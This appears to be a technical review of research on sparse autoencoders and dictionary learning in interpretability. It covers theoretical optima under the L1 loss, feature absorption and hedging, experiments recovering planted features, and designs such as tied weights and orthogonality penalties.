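When a trained autoencoder learns a mixture, the cause may be the loss, the encoder or the optimiser. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) isolates the effect of the loss by studying its optima directly. It uses the standard L1 loss and, like Levine's theorem on nested pairs, exact coding instead of an encoder. Dorrell assumes nothing about how the data arose and derives a condition that every optimum must meet. The condition depends on the range of values that one latent covers while another is off, so correlation matters only when it restricts that range.

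### Mixing one latent into another

Suppose the directions of two latents are at an angle θ. Subtracting a small multiple of latent 2's activation from latent 1, and adding the same multiple of latent 1's direction to latent 2's column, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Total activation falls in proportion to latent 2's average activation times (1 − cos θ), where the cosine accounts for the longer column. But activations can't be negative. If latent 2 sometimes fires while latent 1 is off, the change would push latent 1 below zero on those inputs. The only remedy within this kind of change is to raise latent 1 on every input and let the bias cancel the rise. The higher latent 2 goes on those inputs, the more this adds to total activation.

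The opposite change adds a little of latent 2's activity to latent 1, which normally raises the total activation. But if the two latents are never off together, latent 1 is now always above zero, and the bias can replace the constant part of its activity without adding to the total activation.

An optimum has to resist both changes, which gives

lowest ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ highest

where "lowest" and "highest" are latent 2's smallest and largest activations on the inputs where latent 1 is off, divided by its average over all inputs. The middle term is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. The same must hold with the latents swapped. The table applies the rule to pairs that fire at fixed strengths.

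| Pair | Latent 2 while latent 1 is off | Latent 1 while latent 2 is off | Angles that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each on 10% of inputs | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Any |
| Each on 10%, together on 9.9% | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Any |
| Nested: parent (latent 1) on 25%, child (latent 2) on 5% | 0 only | 0 to 4 | Identical directions only |
| The nested data after absorption: parent alone on 20%, joint latent on 5% | 0 to 20 | 0 to 5 | Any |
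| Never both off, each on 60% | 1.67 only | 1.67 only | 132° only |

The features in the second row have a correlation of 0.99 but still pass, because on the rare inputs where one fires alone, it fires at full strength. One such input is enough. The nested pair fails only the parent's side of the test. The child never fires without the parent, so nothing limits the subtraction, and subtracting fully produces absorption.

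Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on independent features, on features that were never off together, and on correlated features that still covered their ranges. Dorrell also varied the angle between the two feature directions and scored how much each latent's activity depended on both features. Substantial mixing appeared only when the features were closely aligned and never off together, as the condition predicted.

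A dictionary can pass this test without minimising the loss, however, because the condition does not contain λ and rules out only changes that lower the loss in direct proportion to their size. At λ = 0.1, the features in the second row occur together often enough that a dictionary of f₁ and the joint direction has a lower loss than the planted one. The colours and shapes of Anders and colleagues give a cleaner example. When a colour and a shape always have equal strength, the planted cross passes the test. Yet turning the whole cross by a small angle φ multiplies the total activation by cos φ, which lowers the loss, so the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum.

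### Many latents at once

With more than two latents, each input on which latent d is off gives a point with one coordinate for each other latent. The coordinate is that latent's activation divided by its average, minus 1, so it is −1 when the latent is off. The negated cosines between d's direction and the other latents' directions must lie in the convex hull of these points, meaning they equal some weighted average of the points. With only one other latent, this condition is the table's rule.

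A set of features can fail the full condition even when every pair passes. Suppose that three features exclude one another, each fires on 30% of inputs, and the second and third both have a cosine of −0.7 with the first. Each pair passes. But reaching the required point takes a weight of 0.51 on the inputs with the second feature and 0.51 on those with the third, and weights can't add up to more than 1. Dorrell reduces the condition to a sum when features exclude one another and sometimes none fires. For each feature, every other feature's firing rate is multiplied by 1 minus its cosine with that feature, and the results must add up to at most 1.

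Perpendicular, mutually exclusive features always pass this test, because the other features' rates add up to less than 1. Any set of directions passes if, for each feature, the others together fire on at most half of the inputs.

Splitting and absorption therefore seem to be two ways to fix the same problem. Suppose "dog" is present on 10% of inputs and each of ten breeds on 1%, with never more than one breed at a time. A dictionary with a latent for "dog" and one for each breed fails, because no breed is ever present without "dog". Splitting removes the "dog" latent and gives each breed a latent that also contains the dog direction. If the dog and breed directions are perpendicular and equally strong, any two of these latents have a cosine of 0.5, and the sum for each latent is 9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.045, far below 1. Absorption happens when only some breeds have latents. The "dog" latent then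 fires only for the remaining breeds, and Dorrell describes it as one more exclusive category, "none of the others".

So for any positive λ, two strictly nested features can't both keep their own latents at an optimum of this loss. When a trained autoencoder splits a concept into its special cases, the split is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

### What an optimum can leave out

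A similar condition covers features with no latent at all. Let v be the variance of the missing feature's strength and θ the angle between its direction and that of some latent. Then

(λ/2) × lowest ≤ −v cos θ ≤ (λ/2) × highest

where "lowest" and "highest" are now the extremes of the missing feature's strength, minus its average, while the latent is off. (Dorrell's loss charges 2λ per unit of activation where the loss used here charges λ, hence the halves.)

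Suppose that the missing feature is independent of the latent and fires at strength 1 on 20% of inputs. Its centred strength is −0.2 or 0.8, whether or not the latent is on, and v is 0.16. At λ = 0.1, an optimum can leave the feature out if its cosine with the latent is between −0.25 and 0.06, which includes a perpendicular feature. Now suppose that the missing feature is a child that fires on 5% of inputs, and only with its parent. While the parent's latent is off, the child's centred strength is always −0.05, and the allowed interval shrinks to a single cosine of about 0.05. An optimum therefore can't leave out a perpendicular child, and the parent's latent has to take in some of it.

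Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". The condition helps explain why the penalty affected hedging in some of their runs but not in others. Raising λ widens the interval if the missing feature sometimes fires without the latent, but if the missing feature is a strictly nested child, the interval is a single point at every λ.

As λ falls to zero, the interval shrinks to zero width for every missing feature, and the reconstruction error must be perpendicular to all of the dictionary's latents. The single latent in the hedging experiment satisfied this condition by aligning with the direction of greatest variance.

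Nesting can also be partial, as in Dorrell's example of a "yellow" feature that is strong only in daytime and weak otherwise. Leaving "yellow" out of the dictionary destabilises a "daytime" latent only if the two features' directions point away from each other.

### Unlimited width

Adding latents does not lead an ideal dictionary to the planted features. Replacing two latents that point in different directions with a joint latent always lowers the total activation, as it did for f₁ and f₂, so a dictionary with one latent per data point is a global optimum. Dorrell takes this result from earlier work on matrix factorisation. With N data points, N(N + 1)/2 latents (about half a million for 1,000 data points) are enough to make the problem convex, so every local optimum is global.

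Fewer latents often reach the same loss, because inputs on the same ray from the bias can share one. At small λ, the narrowest global optimum has one latent for each ray from the bias needed to pass through all the data. The best bias at small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. If more than half of the inputs contain no features, the geometric median is zero.

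Counting rays gives the ideal width for the earlier examples:

- A nested pair with fixed strengths needs two, which are the latents of the absorbed dictionary.
- Two features that sometimes fire together and sometimes alone need three.
- Ten independent features with fixed strengths need 1,023, one for every combination.
- If strengths vary independently, almost every input with two active features lies on its own ray, and the number has no limit except the size of the dataset.

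An optimum is global if and only if no input has a reconstruction error with norm above λ/2. The L1 penalty leaves an error of λ/2 along each active latent's direction, so an input that activates two perpendicular latents has an error of norm 0.71λ. The error also exceeds λ/2 whenever two latents with different directions are active together. A dictionary of planted features can therefore be a global optimum only if no two of the features ever fire together.

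Dorrell trained 30 latents on data shaped like a cross in two dimensions, and only the four along its arms ever fired. If a single feature is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the geometric median moves inside the feature's range, and the optimum uses two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent it. Dorrell suggests that this explains the opposite pairs of very common latents that other researchers found in Gemma 2.

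### When theory guarantees recovery

These results are consistent with the many theorems in which dictionary learning recovers the planted directions, because those theorems restrict how features fire, usually by assuming that they fire independently.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, assume that the planted directions form a basis with little overlap and that each feature fires independently with a random strength. With K features, the planted dictionary is then very likely to be a local optimum of the L1 criterion once the number of samples reaches a multiple of K log K. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the planted dictionary to be a local optimum. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, it remains one until the average number of active features reaches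 the order of 1/μ², or roughly a hundred for an overlap of 0.1. They either let each feature fire independently at the same rate or draw a fixed number of active features at random, so every pair is equally likely to fire together. They also assume exactly as many features as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

Later work relaxed these assumptions only slowly. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) proves convergence without assuming that all sets of features are about equally likely, and describes this as the first such result. It leaves to future work the probabilities with which pairs of features occur together, which distinguish an independent pair from a nested one.

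In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an autoencoder that uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder and has no bias or L1 penalty. They prove that its lowest-loss solution is unique and recovers the true feature strengths exactly if the features fire independently, are so rare that almost no input contains two, and have directions with no positive dot product between any pair. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet the last condition.

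When features occur together, recovery can fail even if the weights are correct. In one of their examples, two features share a dimension and point in opposite directions. When they fire at strengths 1.0 and 0.8, they partly cancel, so the latents are 0.2 and 0. This doesn't happen if the two features never fire together, as with the pairs of anticorrelated features that point in opposite directions in the networks of Elhage and colleagues.

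Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the analysis to TopK autoencoders and other variants. They replace the loss with a sum over inputs that contain a single feature, and show that the planted dictionary brings this sum close to zero if the directions overlap little enough. If each of n features fires with probability at most p, the replacement changes the loss by no more than n²p²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. The theorem allows p up to 1/n, but at that rate the bound equals C and is uninformative. It is useful only when most inputs contain no features.

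Their benchmark is well outside this range, with 1,000 independent features that each fire on 1% of inputs, or ten per input on average. A TopK autoencoder still recovered 85% of the features at a cosine of 0.95, so extreme rarity isn't necessary for recovery. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder recovered none.

Correlation weakens the argument more than a higher firing rate does. The bound relies on two rare features almost never firing together, which is false if one usually fires with the other, and Tang and colleagues list the assumption of independence among their limitations. Nesting weakens the argument even more, because a child that never fires without its parent is absent from every single-feature input. The child therefore has zero weight in the simplified loss, and a dictionary can ignore it without increasing that loss.

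Other researchers ask only whether two training runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two autoencoders trained on the same data will have nearly the same latents if both reconstruct almost perfectly, if the latents that fire are distinct enough in direction, and if the latents fire in varied enough combinations. The last condition requires that, for each latent, there are two inputs that share that latent and no other. A child's latent that fires only when its parent's latent does violates this condition. But after absorption the two latents are mutually exclusive and satisfy it. The theorem can therefore apply to two runs that both learn the absorbed dictionary, so their agreement is not evidence that they found the planted one.

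### Getting stuck on a mixture

The mixtures that Dorrell describes all lower the loss, but Tang and colleagues describe mixtures that raise it and may still trap training. Their example has two perpendicular features, two latents, and a limit of one active latent per input. Latent 1 fires for both features and has a decoder direction halfway between them, while latent 2 never fires. Changing only the decoder cannot lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder, as long as latent 1 still fires for both features and latent 2 for neither. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. Its loss is 1, while the planted dictionary's loss is 0.

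The example requires the two features to be equally common and equally strong. If one matters more, improving the decoder and encoder in turn rotates latent 1 towards it, so the mixture is no longer a resting point. Even with equal features, latent 1 can rotate all the way to one feature without changing the loss, which stays high because the second latent is silent. Tang and colleagues state a theorem that such minima exist for every grouping of features into shared latents, but the unequal pair appears to be a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

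They have better evidence that silent latents leave training stuck at a higher loss. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, they restarted silent latents after 5,000 training steps and reached a lower final loss than without restarts.

Their account of absorption shows less than Dorrell's. They prove that if an encoder can group a parent's special cases under one latent, then some encoder can also split one case off into its own latent. This shows that the absorbed pattern is possible but not why training would favor it, which the L1 penalty does explain.

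It is unclear how far Dorrell's results carry over to trained autoencoders. Dorrell acknowledges that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The results also assume that activations are chosen freely for each input, which an ordinary encoder can match if the decoder columns are perpendicular, but generally not in superposition. They apply to the L1 penalty, whereas a TopK autoencoder allowed enough active latents has no comparable reason to reduce total activation. An optimiser may also never reach an optimum. Plascencia's trained autoencoders merged no nested pair, but they didn't recover the full planted dictionary in any of 200 runs. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents were far from any planted feature.

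## What do trained autoencoders find when hundreds or thousands of features are planted?

Trained autoencoders recover nearly all of several hundred planted features in some experiments and almost none in others. Conjecture's 2022 experiment is at the high end, and Plascencia's runs, none of which found the full dictionary, are at the low end. Correlation explains little of this gap, because autoencoders can fail just as badly on independent features. More of it comes from the number of features active at once relative to the number of dimensions, and from the rule that decides which latents fire.

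### The first large test

In the Conjecture experiment, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. About five features fired on each input, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers made some features more common than others and used correlated Gaussian numbers to correlate their firing probabilities.

A plain L1 autoencoder with 512 latents recovered almost all the planted directions when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. Others later replicated the result, and one group released its code because the original code was proprietary.

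The experiment is weak evidence about the effects of correlation. Because the generator makes a separate draw for each feature, even two features with identical Gaussian numbers would fire together only about a third more often than they would by chance. At the average firing rate of 1%, their correlation would be about 0.003.

Dictionaries up to eight times as wide scored almost as well on mean maximum cosine similarity, but thousands of surplus latents could have represented combinations of features without lowering that score. Wider dictionaries also seemed to need a higher L1 coefficient, partly because the loss used the mean activation over all latents instead of the sum, so doubling the width halved the penalty on each activation.

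The same checks gave very different results on a small language model. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the toy data harder in *Minor sparse coding update*, with 512 features in 64 dimensions and firing rates that followed a power law.

### No recovery in 3,500 runs

Plascencia's experiment comes from Levine's list of open problems, which specifies it in detail. For two nested features, the theory predicts that the best dictionary merges them. The aim was to find out when merging gives way to recovery in a larger dictionary. The data work as follows:

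- There are 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs.
- A chosen share of the pairs, from none to all, is nested.
- A nested child fires on 1 in 1,024 inputs, always with its parent. Every other feature fires on 1 in 32.
- Active features have strengths between 1 and 2.

Plascencia trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and counted a run as a recovery only if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The first 200 runs followed the specified protocol, in which every update uses all 262,144 training inputs. Another 3,300 used random batches and covered every combination of 11 levels of nesting, five penalties and three widths. None of the 3,500 runs recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. Recovery was possible in only 2,400 of them, because the other 1,100 had 128 latents for 256 features.

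In the 200 runs, latents matched only 215 of 51,200 features. The best setting in the larger grid matched 4.6% of the features on average. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with an error of roughly 0.1% of the input's squared length or less, because the autoencoders activated a large part of the dictionary on every input. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. As a share of the dictionary, the learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the planted ones. The table shows the runs with 256 latents at the strongest penalty, with the densities converted to counts.

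| Pairs nested | Planted features active per input | Latents firing per input | Median cosine of a feature with its nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 123 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 123 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 122 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 4.9 | 120 | 0.54 |
| All | 4.1 | 115 | 0.47 |

The nearest of 256 random latents would have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature. The trained latents are closer than that, but most contain much more of other features than of the one they match best.

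In the first row, the features are independent because none are nested, and recovery still failed completely. The experiment therefore can't show how nesting damages a good dictionary, because it never produced one. The absence of merges is also weak evidence against absorption. A latent counted as merged only if it lay within 0.05 of a combination of exactly two features, so one that mixed five would not count.

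Even the slight decline at high nesting has two possible causes, because nesting a pair makes the child both dependent on its parent and 32 times rarer. A nested child appears in about 256 training inputs, compared with about 8,200 for an ordinary feature. Plascencia points out this confound and proposes a control that matches the firing rates.

Plascencia tested two simple explanations for the failure. At the setting with the best median cosine, doubling the number of updates raised that cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. With random batches, it reached 0.739 and stayed flat for the last 140,000 steps, and training took under ten minutes instead of about ten hours. In each setting, all 20 starting points ended with nearly the same loss. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help, at least at the setting with the best median cosine.

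### Independent features can be hard enough

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* deliberately uses uncorrelated features, planting 3,200 of them independently in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input. All four autoencoder designs tested had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a mismatch in width or L0 could not explain a failure. All features were equally common in one setting, while firing rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6% in the other.

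| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, as well as from larger groups of them. All the designs that failed at equal rates still explained about 67% of the variance.

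When features fired at unequal rates, the autoencoders recovered almost only the common ones. This is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all firings under the stated distribution. The rest therefore have very little effect on the loss. But the most common 9% account for only about 59% of firings, so the other three designs missed many features that mattered for reconstruction.

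TopK's success is the most informative result because it shows that 3,200 features in 100 dimensions are not too many to find. The paper attributes this success to TopK's hard limit on active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK limits only the total across a batch, which may make it easier to reconstruct inputs from the wrong directions. TopK should still mix independent features slightly when more than k are active, as the two-feature example showed. But a latent rotated by 6 degrees still has a cosine of 0.99 with the true feature, so a recovery threshold of 0.8 would not detect the mixing.

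An appendix reports tests of the same designs on *SynthSAEBench*'s structured data. TopK again came first, with a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50, while explaining 77% to 89% of the variance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the benchmark also changes the number of dimensions, the firing rates and the true L0, which is 34. The paper nevertheless treats the result as confirmation.

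The scores are also hard to interpret. The appendix lists the same hyperparameters as for independent features, which would mean 3,200 latents. But 3,200 latents can't have an average best cosine of 0.83 with 16,384 nearly perpendicular features. Either the dictionaries were wider, or the average covered latents instead of planted features.

### Hierarchy and correlation at scale

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to combine these complications. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and their firing rates range from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each parent has four mutually exclusive children and the deepest features are three levels below the root. It also adds weak random correlations between features.

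The generator assigns common features to the upper levels of the trees. The 4,096 most common features, one for each latent in the recommended autoencoder, therefore include every feature in the top three levels but only 1,408 of the 8,192 at the bottom. If the latents track the most common features, most parents on the third level will have latents while most of their children have none. This is the condition for hedging, while absorption can occur in pairs where both features have latents. Either fault could therefore cause a low score on the benchmark, and the score alone doesn't show which one did.

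Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million inputs each, with five random seeds at every L0 from 15 to 45. The ranking depended on what they measured:

- Matryoshka autoencoders had the best directions and the best match between latent firings and feature firings, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly.
- Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed best and had poor directions and firing. They have no separate encoder and choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.
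- BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other and fell between these two on both counts.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the *Sanity Checks* appendix, where Matryoshka came last at both values of L0. Training details may explain part of the conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders at low L0 had many latents that almost never fired, and reduced the problem by adding a loss term designed for this architecture.

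They then varied the strength of the random correlations from 0 to 0.25 on the generator's scale, at an L0 of 25. Stronger correlation raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, whose result they attribute to dead latents. It also slightly lowered F1. Higher explained variance with lower F1 is the pattern expected from hedging. The effect on the directions was mixed. Changing the number of shared random numbers used to generate the correlations made almost no difference.

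The effect was small partly because the planted correlations were small. The generator scales all correlations down if any feature depends too much on the shared numbers. With 16,384 features and 25 shared numbers, this rule takes effect at a setting of about 0.13, so settings from there up to 0.25 should all produce roughly the same correlations. At that limit, the underlying Gaussian numbers of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative. Two positively correlated features that each fire on 1% of inputs would then fire together about 70% more often than by chance. The nested pair with rates of 1% and 10% fired together ten times as often as by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and superposition overshadowed the random correlations.

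Making each feature's strength vary more from one input to the next had a clearer effect. The directions improved, but F1 fell for every design because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. The plain L1 autoencoder had the best directions in this setting, though it did poorly on every measure in a version with deeper trees.

### Why the results disagree

If an encoder row points along its feature, the other active features add error to its estimate of that feature's strength. When feature directions are random and strengths are similar, the typical error is about √(active features / dimensions) times a feature's strength. The table compares the experiments, including *Beyond SAEs*, which varied the number of independent features while keeping an average of 60 active.

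| Experiment | Planted features per dimension | Active per input | Typical error in a reading | Latents per planted feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 2 | 5 | 14% | 1 to 8 | Nearly all directions found |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 21 | 34 | 21% | 0.25 | Partial; best F1 0.88 |
| *Beyond SAEs* | 4 to 16 | 60 | 28% | 1 | Nearly all found at 4, few at 16 |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 4 | 8 | 35% | 0.5 to 2 | Under 5% of features matched |
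| *Sanity Checks*, equal rates | 32 | 20 | 45% | 1 | TopK 99.9%, other designs almost none |

Crowding explains the difference between the Conjecture and Plascencia results fairly well. Plascencia planted half as many features, but in a quarter of the dimensions and with more features active, so each reading was two and a half times as noisy. Crowding doesn't explain everything, because TopK succeeded in the noisiest setting.

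In *Beyond SAEs*, recovery can fail abruptly as features are added, even when the noise in each reading stays the same. With 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, TopK latents had an average matched cosine of 0.98. This fell to 0.81 at 6,144 features, 0.23 at 9,216, and 0.18 at 12,288, which is little better than random directions. ReLU autoencoders held up longer, with 0.78 at 9,216 features, so TopK is not always the better choice. Making some features much rarer than others also lowered recovery. *Beyond SAEs* suggests that this sensitivity may explain why some earlier synthetic studies reported success and others failure.

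The penalties also differed. With each loss written as squared error plus λ times total activation, Conjecture's autoencoders succeeded with λ between about 0.015 and 0.15, on features with an average strength of 0.5. Plascencia tested λ from 0.0002 to 0.02, on features with an average strength of 1.5. Relative to feature strength, Plascencia's strongest penalty was less than half the weakest one that worked for Conjecture, so a stronger penalty might have produced sparser codes. However, Plascencia's strongest penalty gave worse directions and denser codes than the second strongest.

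In Plascencia's runs, extra width helped most. Doubling the latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at one setting, though it also split some features across several latents. Conjecture found no harm in extra latents. By contrast, three quarters of the features in *SynthSAEBench* have no latent, so no training method could recover all of them.

The recovery tests also range from lenient to very strict. Conjecture averaged the best cosines, *Sanity Checks* counted features above 0.8, and Plascencia required every feature to exceed 0.95. TopK's 99.9% recovery in *Sanity Checks* would fail Plascencia's test because a few features are missing. Plascencia's result would still be a failure under a milder test, since the best of the ten settings in the main experiment found only 34 of 256 features at a cosine threshold of 0.90.

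### Objective, encoder or training

The table gives a rough estimate, based on the settings in Plascencia's experiment, of how the planted dictionary's loss compares with that of the alternatives. It uses that experiment's loss (half the squared error plus λ times the total activation), with no nesting and the strongest penalty, λ = 0.01. The middle row is a dictionary that ignores the planted features and has two latents for each of the 64 axes, one in each direction.

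| Autoencoder | Squared error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dictionary with the exact planted strengths | 0 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Two latents for each axis, 64 firing at a time | 0 | 28 | 0.28 |
| Planted directions as encoder and decoder, with the best shared scale and threshold | About 4 | About 19 | About 2.3 |

With the right activations, the planted dictionary has less than half the loss of the axis dictionary, so the L1 objective ranks the two correctly. An ordinary encoder can't supply those activations, because it computes each one in a single step from a noisy reading. When the planted directions also serve as the encoder, the loss is about eight times that of the axis dictionary. The dense solutions therefore probably result from combining a weak penalty with a simple encoder, and a better optimiser for the same autoencoder might find something just as dense.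 This estimate is not conclusive, because an encoder fitted to the planted dictionary would have a lower loss than one that uses the planted directions. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the many features, the finite sample or the path of training is responsible, and plans a comparison with exact coding.

Other experiments also suggest that the encoder causes some of the error. When *Beyond SAEs* recomputed the activations with the dictionary fixed, the correlation between latent activations and planted strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for a ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 features. For the TopK autoencoder with 12,288 features, it stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary directions were wrong, which better activations could not fix.

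Encoder errors may cause the bad directions, since training adjusts each decoder column according to the activations the encoder produces. *Beyond SAEs* tested this by optimising the activations for every input throughout training and making two further changes for stability. This method recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, using the same data on which ordinary autoencoders failed, so the data contained enough information to recover them.

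*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) planted 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active. A similar method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training inputs, but more data did not close the gap for sparse autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues give a reason to expect this: computing the sparse code in one pass is difficult even when the dictionary is known, and earlier work needed a specialised recurrent network to learn it well.

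The encoder's limits are a less convincing explanation for the results on *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression on the activations for each of the 4,096 most common features and reached an average F1 of 0.97. Each classifier is a direction plus a threshold, like a row of an ordinary encoder, so an encoder could detect these features much better than the best autoencoder, which reached 0.88. The objective or the training must therefore be leading the encoder to the wrong weights. The shortage of latents is an obvious candidate, because it makes squared error reward mixing features.

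A more flexible encoder can even recover features less accurately when there are fewer latents than features. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, matching pursuit explained more variance, but its latents' directions and firing matched the planted features less well. It probably approximated the 12,288 features without a latent by using latents that overlapped them. This is compatible with the result in *Beyond SAEs*, where the successful method had a latent for every feature and the data had no correlations or hierarchy.

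There is less direct evidence of optimisation failure. At an L0 of 15, some BatchTopK and Matryoshka latents in *SynthSAEBench* fired so rarely that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect training had settled into poor local minima. The contrast between TopK and BatchTopK in *Sanity Checks* could have the same cause, or BatchTopK could have a lower loss with the wrong directions than with the planted ones. Starting a BatchTopK autoencoder from the planted dictionary would distinguish these explanations. If training moved away from that dictionary, as it did with five correlated features and too low an L0, the objective would be the cause.

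The effect of correlation at this scale also needs a cleaner test, starting from data on which an autoencoder recovers independent features. The TopK setting with equal firing rates is a good candidate. Researchers could then make pairs of features nested or correlated without changing any firing rates, so any loss of recovery would be due to the dependence alone.

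## Can a different design keep correlated features apart?

Several designs keep a parent's latent firing when its child is present, at least on small planted trees. None reliably prevents hedging when the dictionary is too narrow. Some of the largest reported gains come from language models, where researchers have only indirect scores.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a parent latent whose encoder differs from its decoder, and a tied autoencoder can't have one. Some of the researchers behind *A is for Absorption* trained a tied autoencoder on their data, which had four features including one nested pair, and it recovered all four.

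Tied weights also helped when there were more latents than features. The researchers planted four independent features, each firing on 20% of inputs, and trained eight latents. An ordinary autoencoder used one latent for two features together, as the arithmetic for spare latents predicts, and two latents for a single feature. The tied autoencoder learned one latent per feature and left the other four dead. It did the same when one feature became the parent of two others. A tied latent for a pair would lie along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so it would fire at 0.71 when f₁ is present alone. The latent for f₁ would also still fire when both features are present, so adding the pair latent saves nothing.

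Tied weights should fail to separate some nested pairs even at full width. Two perpendicular latents, (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, each serving as both encoder and decoder, reconstruct f₁ and f₁ + f₂ exactly. When the parent f₁ is present alone, both latents fire and their total activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for the planted solution. When the child f₂ is also present, only the first latent fires, again at 1.41, compared with 2 for the planted solution. Under an L1 penalty, the mixed latents therefore have the lower loss when the child is present on more than about 41% of the parent's inputs. In the four-feature data, it was present on 20%.

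The published failures came from dictionaries with too few latents. The researchers planted 20 perpendicular features and trained five tied latents. Features later in the list were weaker but more common, and features 4 to 8 accounted for the most squared error. When all the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered exactly those five. Then the researchers made feature 12, which had no latent, fire whenever feature 5 or 7 did. The latents for 5 and 7 each took in part of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other's feature. The negative parts probably offset the surplus of feature 12 when both latents fire. This is hedging, with feature 12 as the missing parent. The result was worse when feature 6 was the parent, because the autoencoder then used two mixed latents for features 5, 6 and 7 and used the freed latent for feature 3.

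The mixed latents were recognisable because they fired strongly when their own feature was present and weakly when feature 12 occurred without it. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the cosine between a latent's direction and any input on which it fires below a threshold. This recovered all five features in the first case. In the second, no latent was mixed, but none represented feature 6, the most important one for reconstruction.

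On Gemma-2-2B, tied autoencoders still learned what looked like mixtures of features, and the researchers struggled to make the extra penalty work. They suspect that strong and weak activations overlap too much in a real model for a threshold to separate them. So tied weights have fixed absorption only on planted data, and only when there were enough latents.

### Pushing decoder directions apart

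In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till proposed a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions. Composed and absorbed latents both share a direction with other latents, so the penalty discourages them. Till thought reconstruction error would show whether the idea was sound, because the penalty should raise it only slightly if the true features are nearly perpendicular and a lot if they aren't. Too strong a penalty would also push apart the decoder directions of true features that do overlap.

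A reader tried a variant on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. This suggests the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but the trial didn't test whether the latents were better.

In the nested pair from the absorption example, let δ be the amount of parent that the child's decoder column carries, from 0 for none to 1 for full absorption. A little absorption lowers the L1 term by about 0.05λδ, since the two features fire together on 5% of inputs. Till's penalty, with weight γ, adds about γδ, so it removes any incentive to absorb if γ exceeds 0.05λ. A squared penalty adds only γδ², which is negligible for small δ, so some absorption always remains. The loss is lowest at δ = 0.05λ/(2γ), which is 0.01 at λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.25.

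The penalty can't separate features when the mixture is as spread out as the planted dictionary, as with the colours and shapes in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. It also wouldn't prevent the perpendicular mixture of a parent and a common child described above, and it wouldn't have helped the tied autoencoder with five latents, whose mixed latents were already perpendicular. Overlap penalties address composition and absorption, but they can fail to prevent hedging.

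Comparing every pair of latents is expensive in a wide dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, reduced the cost by splitting the latents at random into chunks of 8,192 at each training step. For each latent, they take the highest cosine similarity with any other latent in its chunk, square it and average the results. They trained on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 65,536 latents. In one layer of Gemma, at an L0 of 70, they measured:

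| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Mean cosine with nearest latent | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
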